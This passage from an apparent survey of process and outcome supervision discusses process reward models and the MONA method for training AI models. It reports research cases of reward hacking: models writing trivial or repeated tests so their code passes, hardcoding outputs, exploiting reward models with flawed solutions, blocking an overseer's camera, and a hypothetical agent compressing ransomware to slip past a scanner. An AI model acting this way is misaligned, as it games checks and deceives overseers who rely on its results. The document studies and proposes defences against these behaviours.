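| After a bad mistake | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| After a correction that completes the solution | 1.00 | +0.75 |

The rewards add up to 0.50, which is the final result of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.50. The intermediate chances cancel, so any solution to this problem that ends in the right answer has the same total. The mistake here gets a negative reward because it lowered the chance of success. A mistake that the model reliably repairs would get almost no penalty.

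Jia and colleagues proved that, when designers can check answers or run rollouts, any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward model. "Optimal" here means optimal for getting good outcomes. If the outcome gives a system an incentive to reach a result by steps its overseer would reject, training it this way doesn't remove that incentive.

### Inferring step scores, or asking a judge

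PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no rollouts from individual steps. It starts with two copies of a language model and keeps one fixed. It trains the other so that solutions with right answers become more probable relative to the fixed copy, and solutions with wrong answers less so. The score for a step is

rₜ = β log [π(step t) ÷ π₀(step t)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and fixed copies give to the step after everything before it, and β is a constant. With β = 1, a step whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 0.41, and one whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69. The step scores add up to the score for the whole solution, and training compares only that total with the outcome label. Many ways of dividing the total between the steps would fit one label equally well. The credit lands on the right step only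 if patterns across many solutions push it there.

The evidence suggests that it often lands elsewhere. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on one model with 4 billion parameters, using ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step. Its results are:

| How the model judged steps | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores inferred from 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
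| Training on rollout labels, with a procedure to reduce their noise | 61.7 |
| Following a prompt, with no extra training | 63.8 |
| Writing out its judgement, with rewards from 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |

The inferred scores in this comparison come from the technique that PRIME builds on. After training on rollout labels, the model was slightly worse at finding mistakes than when it was only prompted to look for them.

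This is a large change from 2024, when Luo and colleagues cited evidence that language models were unsuitable as verifiers in mathematics. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus scored about 79 with only a prompt, and the older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. All three did far better than the PRM trained on PRM800K, though that PRM was built on an older and weaker model. Designers can also use a judge to label training data. Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM learned from both rollout labels and a judge's verdicts, and scored 78.3.

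A judge model can read a step and flag a problem with it even when the final answer is right, which neither rollouts nor inferred scores can do directly. But its judgments can be wrong, and the kinds of error it misses will go uncorrected in any model trained on them.

### Claims that a program can check

In some domains, software can test the steps themselves. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess to develop a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first trained models on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. Each analysis compares three candidate moves and makes specific claims about them, such as whether a move captures a piece and how likely it is to win. Because the layout is fixed, a simple program can find each claim and check it against the rules or Stockfish, a powerful chess engine.

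Reinforcement learning then used the reward

R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

Here R_form rewards the correct format, R_acc rewards a good final move, and each rₖ is a mark from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim. The constant λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the kinds of claim with the lowest recent marks. A claimed winning chance gets a mark of 1 if it is close enough to the engine's figure, and the mark falls steadily to 0 as the error grows.

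Kim and colleagues compared this reward with one for the final move alone, using each to train the models that had already learned the layout. The last column shows how often a model chose the move it had rated highest in its own analysis.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in claimed winning chance | Choice matches analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, layout only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
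| Qwen 8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen 8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B, layout only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Llama 8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome training made both models much better at chess but worsened their written analysis. The Llama model then contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims as well repaired the analysis without reducing accuracy. Predictions of how play would continue improved least, probably because they require deep search.

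Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in grade-school maths with a much smaller model. The model got about 76% of answers right with either the combined reward or the outcome reward, but 90.5% of its arithmetic claims were correct with the combined reward, compared with 65.8% with the outcome reward.

The way steps are checked matters a lot. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the process reward counts steps that match the reference solution. Training on that reward alone produced 63.7% right answers on GSM8K, against 53.8% for the outcome reward, so the denser feedback helped the model learn. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before any training. The paper's abstract gives the opposite impression. The process-trained model wrote long, repetitive solutions,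 as one might expect when the reward counts matching numbers and never checks whether one line follows from another. A mixture with 90% of the weight on process produced slightly fewer right answers (61.1%) but far more well-formed solutions (60%).

Checking programs are the most direct way to get valid steps, but they only work for claims that someone has thought to include and that can be checked with little effort. Stockfish can evaluate chess moves, but no similar program exists for most of the work that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind, such as judging a long-term policy.

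### What the equivalence theorem covers

If outcome labels are cheap and step labels are expensive, it matters how much information designers lose by relying on outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the length of the trajectory. The extra data needed may grow as a fixed power of the length, but not exponentially.

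The main assumption is coverage, which means that the data must contain, often enough, every pair of situation and action that the policy of interest would encounter. In a building with 20 rooms in a row and two doors from each room to the next, someone who picks doors at random uses each door in about half of their walks, so the data cover every pair of room and door well. Any particular route through all 20 rooms, however, comes up only once in about a million walks. Jia and colleagues proved that covering the separate pairs is enough for outcome supervision, which researchers had expected to need good coverage of whole routes.

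Language models don't fit this picture well. When a model solves a problem, the situation includes all the text so far, so covering the last situation means covering all the steps that led to it. The coverage requirement can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the text. The guarantee is most useful when different paths lead to the same situations, or when the data come from a policy close to the one of interest.

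The theorem also leaves out three things that matter in practice. It counts trajectories but not the computation needed to extract step rewards from them. It takes the data as given, so it does not cover how a system finds good trajectories. It compares policies by their total reward, so it does not cover whether a person could read or check the steps.

The exploration problem is severe for small models. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every solution fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *VeriGate* found that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

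### When long tasks hide the mistake

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies what happens when the coverage requirement does grow exponentially. Suppose two versions of a process differ only at step t, where one is sound and the other may contain an error. Emadi asks how many final results an observer would need to tell them apart.

Let Δ² measure how different the two versions are immediately after step t. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, because good and bad situations can lead to the same place. By the end of a process with H steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² is left, and the number of results required grows in inverse proportion. With n results, an observer can evaluate only steps within roughly this distance of the end:

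critical horizon ≈ ln(nΔ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

With a million results, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the horizon is about 110 steps. If η is 0.7, it falls to 32. More data helps little; when η is 0.9, doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps.

Running many rollouts from the same point doesn't remove the limit, since their results tend to be correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of rollouts is worth at most ten independent ones. Emadi proposes placing checks along the way. To keep the amount of data manageable, the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the task.

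How severe the problem is depends on η, which differs between tasks. If every distinct situation leads to a distinct next one, η can be 1 and no information about earlier steps is lost. η can fall when a model repairs its earlier mistakes. A model that does this often gets better results, but those results reveal less about which steps were wrong.

### When outcome training teaches step checking

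Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to recognise wrong steps even though it was trained only on whether final answers were right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* produces this effect deliberately. Its model writes out its thoughts before it labels the steps and judges the final answer, and it is rewarded only for a correct verdict on that answer. Thoughts that identify real mistakes tend to lead to correct verdicts, so training reinforces them.

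The researchers derived a lower limit on how much the written thoughts must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − G

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything. E is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate. G is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the correctness of every step were known. If U is 0.9 bits, G is 0.1 bits, and the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, then E is about 0.47 bits and the thoughts must carry at least U − E − G = 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

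The formula also implies that the method should fail when the model can guess the outcome without working through the solution, because U is then small and the thoughts need not contain anything useful. A related failure occurred in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts on outcomes improved quickly, but its step labels got worse after an early peak, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. A version of that model with more prior training in step-by-step reasoning improved on both. The gains also depended on writing out the thoughts. Training raised the ProcessBench score of the 4-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison by 13.9 points when the model wrote its reasoning first, and by 0.7 when it gave only labels.

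G is large when a task can fail even though each recorded step looks fine. This is common for agents that search the web or use software tools, since they may fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively. On a test of finding the first wrong step in such agents' work, the same training raised average accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%. Outcome training can therefore produce a good checker of mathematical steps, but it is much less effective for long tasks that use tools.

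### DeepSeek's decision and the exploitation of PRMs

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned mainly from rewards for right answers. The company's researchers had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labeling did not scale. They also expected a learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would take more computing power and complicate the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but thought the benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

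When a PRM ranks a fixed set of solutions, it can only choose something the generator would have written anyway. When the PRM supplies the training reward, the generator changes to score higher and can learn to exploit any systematic error in the PRM.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With a PRM that estimates the chance of success, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With a PRM that looks for the first wrong step, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only an opening remark that contained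 no mistakes.

To find out how much of the gain under the success-estimating PRM came from style, the researchers had the trained model solve new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169, or 43% of the total gain. The rest of the gain may not reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy had barely changed.

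Before this training, both kinds of PRM had seemed robust to changes in style. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores almost always changed by less than 0.1. Testing a PRM on existing text therefore reveals little about what a model will find when trained against it. The two PRMs differed in their sensitivity to logic. Inserting a false assumption lowered the error-finding PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but lowered the success-estimating PRM's score by only 0.15.

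They also searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smallest PRM, adding 100 optimised tokens raised their average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems that the search had not used. The same attack raised scores only slightly on a larger PRM of the same type and failed against the error-finding PRM. Although the error-finding PRM resisted this attack, it was the one that failed completely during training.

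These experiments are a harsh test because the model was small and could solve almost none of the AIME problems. It had few real improvements to find, so training was likely to favor changes that raised its reward without improving its answers. *VeriGate* reports a fairer comparison on easier problems. Replacing the outcome check with PRM scores reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 92.3% to 92.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, but a designer who monitors only the PRM score may not notice it.

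### Letting the outcome check take priority

VeriGate gives the outcome check priority over the process reward model (PRM). If some of the sampled solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every solution fails, because outcome rewards then provide no training signal.

In that case, each step's total is its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps. Steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get totals of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The algorithm then subtracts the average total for the problem and divides by the spread. A stylistic habit would therefore not be rewarded if it raised every total for a problem by the same amount, but it would still be rewarded if it raised some solutions' scores more than others'.

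VeriGate reports average accuracy gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains. In absolute terms, average accuracy over six sets of problems rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. The best alternative, another outcome-only algorithm, reached 26.6% with the smaller model, about one point less than VeriGate.

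The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. Without it, the smaller model averaged 21.7%, below plain GRPO. A second PRM that had played no part in training also scored solutions to a set of especially hard problems. The model trained directly on PRM scores got 0.51 from the PRM used in its training and 0.03 from the second one. The gated model got 0.20 and 0.14. Both models still got more than 98% of these problems wrong, so the gate reduced exploitation of the PRM but didn't solve the problems that had triggered its use.

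### Step rewards for agents

Agents that use tools create difficulties that PRMs built for mathematics do not handle. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three such PRMs on an agent that writes and runs code to analyse data. Using one of the PRMs to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but none of the three beat a simple majority vote.

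Process reward models (PRMs) misjudged steps in two ways. They missed silent errors, where code runs without complaint but does the wrong thing. In one case, an agent reported drawing a risk zone on a map and saved the image, but the zone wasn't there. PRMs also gave low scores to useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name, gets an error message and then looks up the real name has learned something about the file, yet a PRM may treat the failed guess as a serious mistake.

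DataPRM, a reward model from Qiu and colleagues, can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. It has a separate category for mistakes the agent can recover from. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 7,000 examples. Using it to choose between attempts improved results by 7.2% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.3% on DABStep, two tests of data analysis. Agents trained with its rewards scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, ahead of agents trained on outcomes alone.

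*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses process information to divide the credit for an outcome among the agent's actions, but never to overrule the outcome. Its method, TASPO, starts with several attempts at the same task. A model extracts advice from the successful ones, such as which action has to come before another, and keeps only the advice that applies to the attempt under review. TASPO then measures how much more likely each action in that attempt becomes when the agent has the advice.

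Actions that the advice supports get a larger share of the credit in a successful attempt and a smaller share of the blame in a failed one. If an attempt earned +1 under GRPO, its three actions might get +1.2, +1.0 and +0.8. If it earned −1, the best-supported action might get −0.8 and the least supported −1.2. The average stays the same, and no action in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward.

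Yang and colleagues tested TASPO with three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, online shopping and questions that require search. TASPO beat GRPO by 10.6 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 1.2 points for the largest model on search questions to 27.4 points for the smallest model on household tasks. Training only on the advice, without outcome rewards, did far worse. One model completed 28.1% of the household tasks that way, compared with 74.2% under GRPO and 86.3% under TASPO.

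TASPO needs at least one success to learn from and otherwise falls back to GRPO, while VeriGate uses step scores only when there are no successes. Designers could in principle use both, but they would still need a reliable check of the final result, which long, open-ended tasks often lack.

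## Rewarding steps by forecast instead of result

Scoring every step does not by itself stop a system from gaming the final result. Standard reinforcement learning adds the step scores together, so a system still benefits from a low-scoring step if it gains more on later steps than it loses on that one. For example, a coding model might write the tests for a program and then the program itself. If it makes the tests far too easy, it may gain more on the program than it loses on the tests.

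In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each step only for that step's reward. The approval is non-myopic because the reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The method puts into practice an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

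Reward hacking can be one-step or multi-step. In one-step reward hacking, a single undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not enough alone. For example, an AI might write easy tests and then a program that passes only those tests.

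MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind harder to detect, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones and can lead into situations that people don't understand. Developers usually notice reward hacking and correct the reward, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody notices it.

### The two objectives

Let rₜ be the reward for step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose the action that maximises

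rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ]

where E means the expected value, n is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces the expected future rewards with a forecast, so the policy maximises

rₜ + fₜ

Here fₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and lead to a program that scores 0.7, while easy tests score 0.8 and lead to a program that scores 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is 1.8, against 1.6 for the thorough ones. MONA favours the thorough tests because it rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, 0.9 against 0.8. It uses the program's score only to reward the step in which the model writes the program.

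Designers can keep their usual training algorithm. They cut each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, add the forecast to each step's reward, and train on those episodes. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told AXRP host Daniel Filan (2025) that chatbot training on human ratings already works much like this, because people rate one response at a time. Designers of a research agent might let it work for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

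### What the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which parts of the future each objective gives an agent reason to control. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher on its objective by setting that quantity directly. They represent the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective.

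Under ordinary training, all the rewards that follow an action count toward its score. The action affects the next situation and, through it, every later situation and reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them.

Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the current reward and the forecast. Its action affects both through the situation it immediately produces, so the agent has a control incentive over that situation as well as over the current reward and forecast. It has no control incentive over later situations or rewards, because they don't affect the current step's reward or forecast.

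The agent's incentive to influence the forecast is a weakness, because the agent can gain by making an action look more useful to the overseer than it is. The proof also assumes that later events don't affect the forecast. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out, the diagram needs an arrow from later situations to the forecast, and the agent again has an incentive to control those situations.

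### A camera and two boxes

Camera Dropbox, a small grid world based on a 2015 proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, makes the difference easy to calculate. An agent pushes boxes around a four-by-four grid. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

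Suppose the intended route takes 8 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The totals are

intended route: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92

blocking route: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

A learner that maximises total reward will block the camera whenever it has time, because the reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps and an episode lasts at most 50.

To simulate MONA's overseer, Farquhar and colleagues first found the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. The forecast for an action is the reward that this one-box policy would collect afterward. If the agent is 8 steps from finishing, a useful move leaves 7 steps, so it earns −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. A move that begins to block the camera might leave the one-box policy 9 steps from finishing, so it earns −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. Lindner explained that blocking gets no credit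 for the second box because the one-box policy would never push it in. The MONA learner therefore takes the useful move without being told that blocking the camera is wrong.

The researchers also tried objectives between the two, which count the actual rewards for a set number of steps, called the optimisation horizon, and then add the forecast. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera when it started in positions where doing so soon brought more reward. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera consistently.

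Training neural networks gave the same contrast. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data that DeepMind released. The ordinary learner hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA learner never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

To test whether MONA only keeps an agent from discovering the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy learned to stop blocking it and push in one box instead, after about as many training steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. In this environment, at least, MONA removes the reward for hacking as well as making the hack harder to find.

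### A model that writes its own tests

The programming experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short Python problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A separate copy of Gemini scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but was not told to check that the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

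The setup stands for work in which people can judge a result only with the help of the system that produced it. The researchers measured how good the programs really were with a separate set of reliable tests not used in training. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training would have had little to improve.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score could influence how the model wrote tests. In ten runs of each, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on the separate tests.

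The models' tests differed before the training curves showed clear reward hacking. One early problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. The ordinarily trained model tested its program only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested its program on whole sentences. Both models were still writing reasonable programs at that stage.

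Later, for a problem about sorting a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted it. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward, and the repeated test ensured that the omission wasn't penalized. Eventually the ordinarily trained model settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed value.

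Filan asked why MONA does not produce easy tests too. Under the grader's written rules, ten copies of one easy, correct test should get full marks, and such tests are the simplest to write. Lindner's best guess was that the grader, despite its instructions, gave somewhat higher scores to more thorough tests. He added that the model did not tend to write trivial tests before training, and MONA gave it no incentive to start. The researchers never tried a grader that scored only correctness.

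The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes the reward for making tests easy, but not that it gives the model a reason to make them thorough. That reason has to come from the overseer's judgement or from what the model already tends to do.

The researchers chose tasks in which reward hacking would be easy to observe, but one task they tried produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. In a series of auctions, two agents could have earned more by agreeing who would win each sale at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

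### When the forecast depends on results

In an experiment with loan applications, ordinary training produced a model whose decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. A model trained with MONA did not use nationality in its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval in this task. After the first step, they had a frozen model, which training did not update, complete the task, and they scored the step by the result. Training was still myopic, but nationality influenced the decisions again. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, so it learned to steer the frozen model instead.

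The approval has to depend on whether a step seems useful to the overseer, without anyone checking what it leads to. This rules out rollout-based step labels, which score a step by how often its continuations succeed. The paper ranks six ways of producing the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves from there | They reject good plans that they could not carry out |
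| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The step may look more useful than it is |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack |
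| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the best choice, and they used this approach in their main experiments with language models.

A more accurate forecast is not always safer. As Filan pointed out, when a step will lead to success through a hack, an overseer who foresees neither the success nor the hack gives the step no credit for that success, and one who foresees both disapproves. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees the success but not the hack, and so rewards the step.

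Lindner thought this combination unlikely in a person imagining the future, though he agreed that a prediction market could have it. Filan gave the example of an agent that hands part of its task to a company or another program. The overseer may know that the company will meet its targets without knowing how. This example is plausible, because managers routinely approve plans based on who will carry them out.

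### Noisy and learned forecasts

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts in Camera Dropbox. With larger errors, a learner that optimised only one step ahead often failed the task. A longer horizon could make up for this, and Lindner recalled that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour despite the errors.

Errors in the forecast narrow the safe range of horizons because the agent must look further ahead to do well, while the number of steps it needs to benefit from blocking the camera stays about the same. Removing the forecast altogether also made a longer horizon necessary, but it led to less hacking than a very noisy forecast did.

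Random errors are a mild test because reward hacks usually require particular actions in a particular order, and an overseer making random mistakes will seldom overrate all of them. Lindner was more concerned about systematic bias, in which an overseer consistently overrates the steps that happen to set up a hack. He expected this to be rare but called it an open question.

Heath replaced the exact forecast in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers, trained on recorded behaviour, estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely to be part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with a learned forecast, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with the exact forecast.

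This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent in that run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. An agent that usually fails to push in one box is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any competent behaviour. Heath took the 91.5% and 0.0% hacking rates from DeepMind's released data without retraining those agents, so these rates don't independently confirm the original result.

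### One-step hacks and the size of a step

MONA does not prevent one-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that hardcoded the expected output for each test input instead of solving the problem. This hack needs no preparation, since it works with thorough tests as well as easy ones. The penalty for long programs, which is separate from MONA, discouraged it.

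How much reward hacking MONA prevents depends on how long each step is. If an agent works for a week before anyone judges it, a week-long scheme fits within one step, so MONA does not prevent it. Very short steps leave less room for schemes, but they require more judgements and limit what the agent can discover. Lindner's rule was to choose the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not reverse. Designers also have to consider how much work the overseer can judge accurately.

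To apply this rule, designers must estimate how long a hack would take. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could control that length by changing how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Outside a toy environment, designers don't know which hacks exist, so they have to guess cautiously.

For an agent that operates a computer, a single click is probably too small a step. In the discussion under *MONA*, a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one author suggested steps of perhaps 100 such actions and recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each step, to prevent simple errors. If an overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the overseer can correct the mistake when judging the next step, so the agent wastes a step but can still make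 the booking.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. An agent chooses between two paths, each with three rewards:

| Path | Rewards | Total after one step | Total after two steps | Total after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1, −10, +100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, +10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent that looks one step ahead can reach a reward hack in the same way, if the hack's first step looks best in the short term. For this reason the researchers could prove only that myopic training removes the incentive to prepare multi-step hacks, not that it rules them out.

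### Strategies that nobody could foresee

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers think a system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it because people could not have predicted its value.

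The loss is clearest in games like Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want. In less well-defined tasks, a baffling strategy with a high reward may be a real discovery or exploit a fault in the reward. If people can't tell which, MONA gives up the discoveries to avoid the exploits.

An agent trained this way can become more skilled than its overseer. Suppose the forecast is the reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the action. The expert's choice is always among the available actions, so the action with the highest score is at least as good as the expert's. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, from any starting point. With a perfect forecast, the agent would earn as much as any agent could.

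Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was a good example. Lee thought about the move for a long time, and commentators began to understand it once they saw it. A panel of top players might have approved it. Filan thought some of the new openings that Go programs have found were better examples, because even strong players may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work.

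How much performance is lost by using MONA therefore depends on how much easier it is to recognise a good step than to think of one. Lindner expected the difference to be large in research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent although he would not have thought of it himself. Filan suggested measuring the difference by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far the program surpassed that player. This would be more informative than the existing experiments, which used easy problems for which people already knew good strategies.

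### Myopic training and myopic agents

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, partly because he doubted that training an agent one step at a time makes it think one step at a time. Language models learn to predict one token after another, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An agent trained with MONA might likewise make long plans, and its goals might differ from the reward it was trained on. It could then choose a step that commits its later behaviour to those goals.

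Farquhar, Lindner and Shah agree that this concern is reasonable. MONA's training gives an agent no reason to plan in this way, but the kind of agent that does well in training might plan that way anyway. The theorem about incentives doesn't settle the question, because it describes what training rewards, not how a trained model reasons. The example of the agent that unlearned camera-blocking doesn't settle it either, because that agent had a bad habit that training could correct, not a hidden goal that led it to behave well during training.

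Ngo also argued that a forecast can bring long-term incentives back. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the overseer expects to like the book, and fails to realise that it will be propaganda for AI, they will approve the paragraph because of the book they expect it to lead to. Lindner agreed that an agent with the highest possible approval might behave this way, but he thought training was unlikely to produce such an agent, because every step towards such a hack would have to look better to the overseer than the honest alternatives.

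Filan replied that this could happen gradually. In his deliberately unrealistic example, an AI system makes a chemical that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and more inclined to approve. The overseer foresees giving that approval, counts it as a good sign, and rewards the system now. Each slightly stronger version then gets a little more reward. Lindner's only answer to this example was that the overseer was letting a future reward leak into the present forecast. Whoever designs the approval has to prevent such leaks, and Lindner said the researchers had no general method for doing so.

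### Advice for the systems of early 2025

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems were too weak and the stakes too low to justify losing performance. A coauthor remarked in the discussion of the blog post that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. The paper recommends improving monitoring first and saving MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect or correct.

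The researchers illustrate that point with an agent trained to make money by operating a computer. It discovers it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch this. But if the developers use ordinary training and penalize the agent when the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer thought it useful for the task.

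Their one exception was that developers might need MONA earlier if they could not tolerate even rare, disguised violations of a safety requirement and did not trust their monitor to catch every one. In other cases, the argument for waiting rested on how rare and visible reward hacking was in early 2025, so it weakens as hacking becomes more common or harder to detect.

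## Copying recorded trajectories

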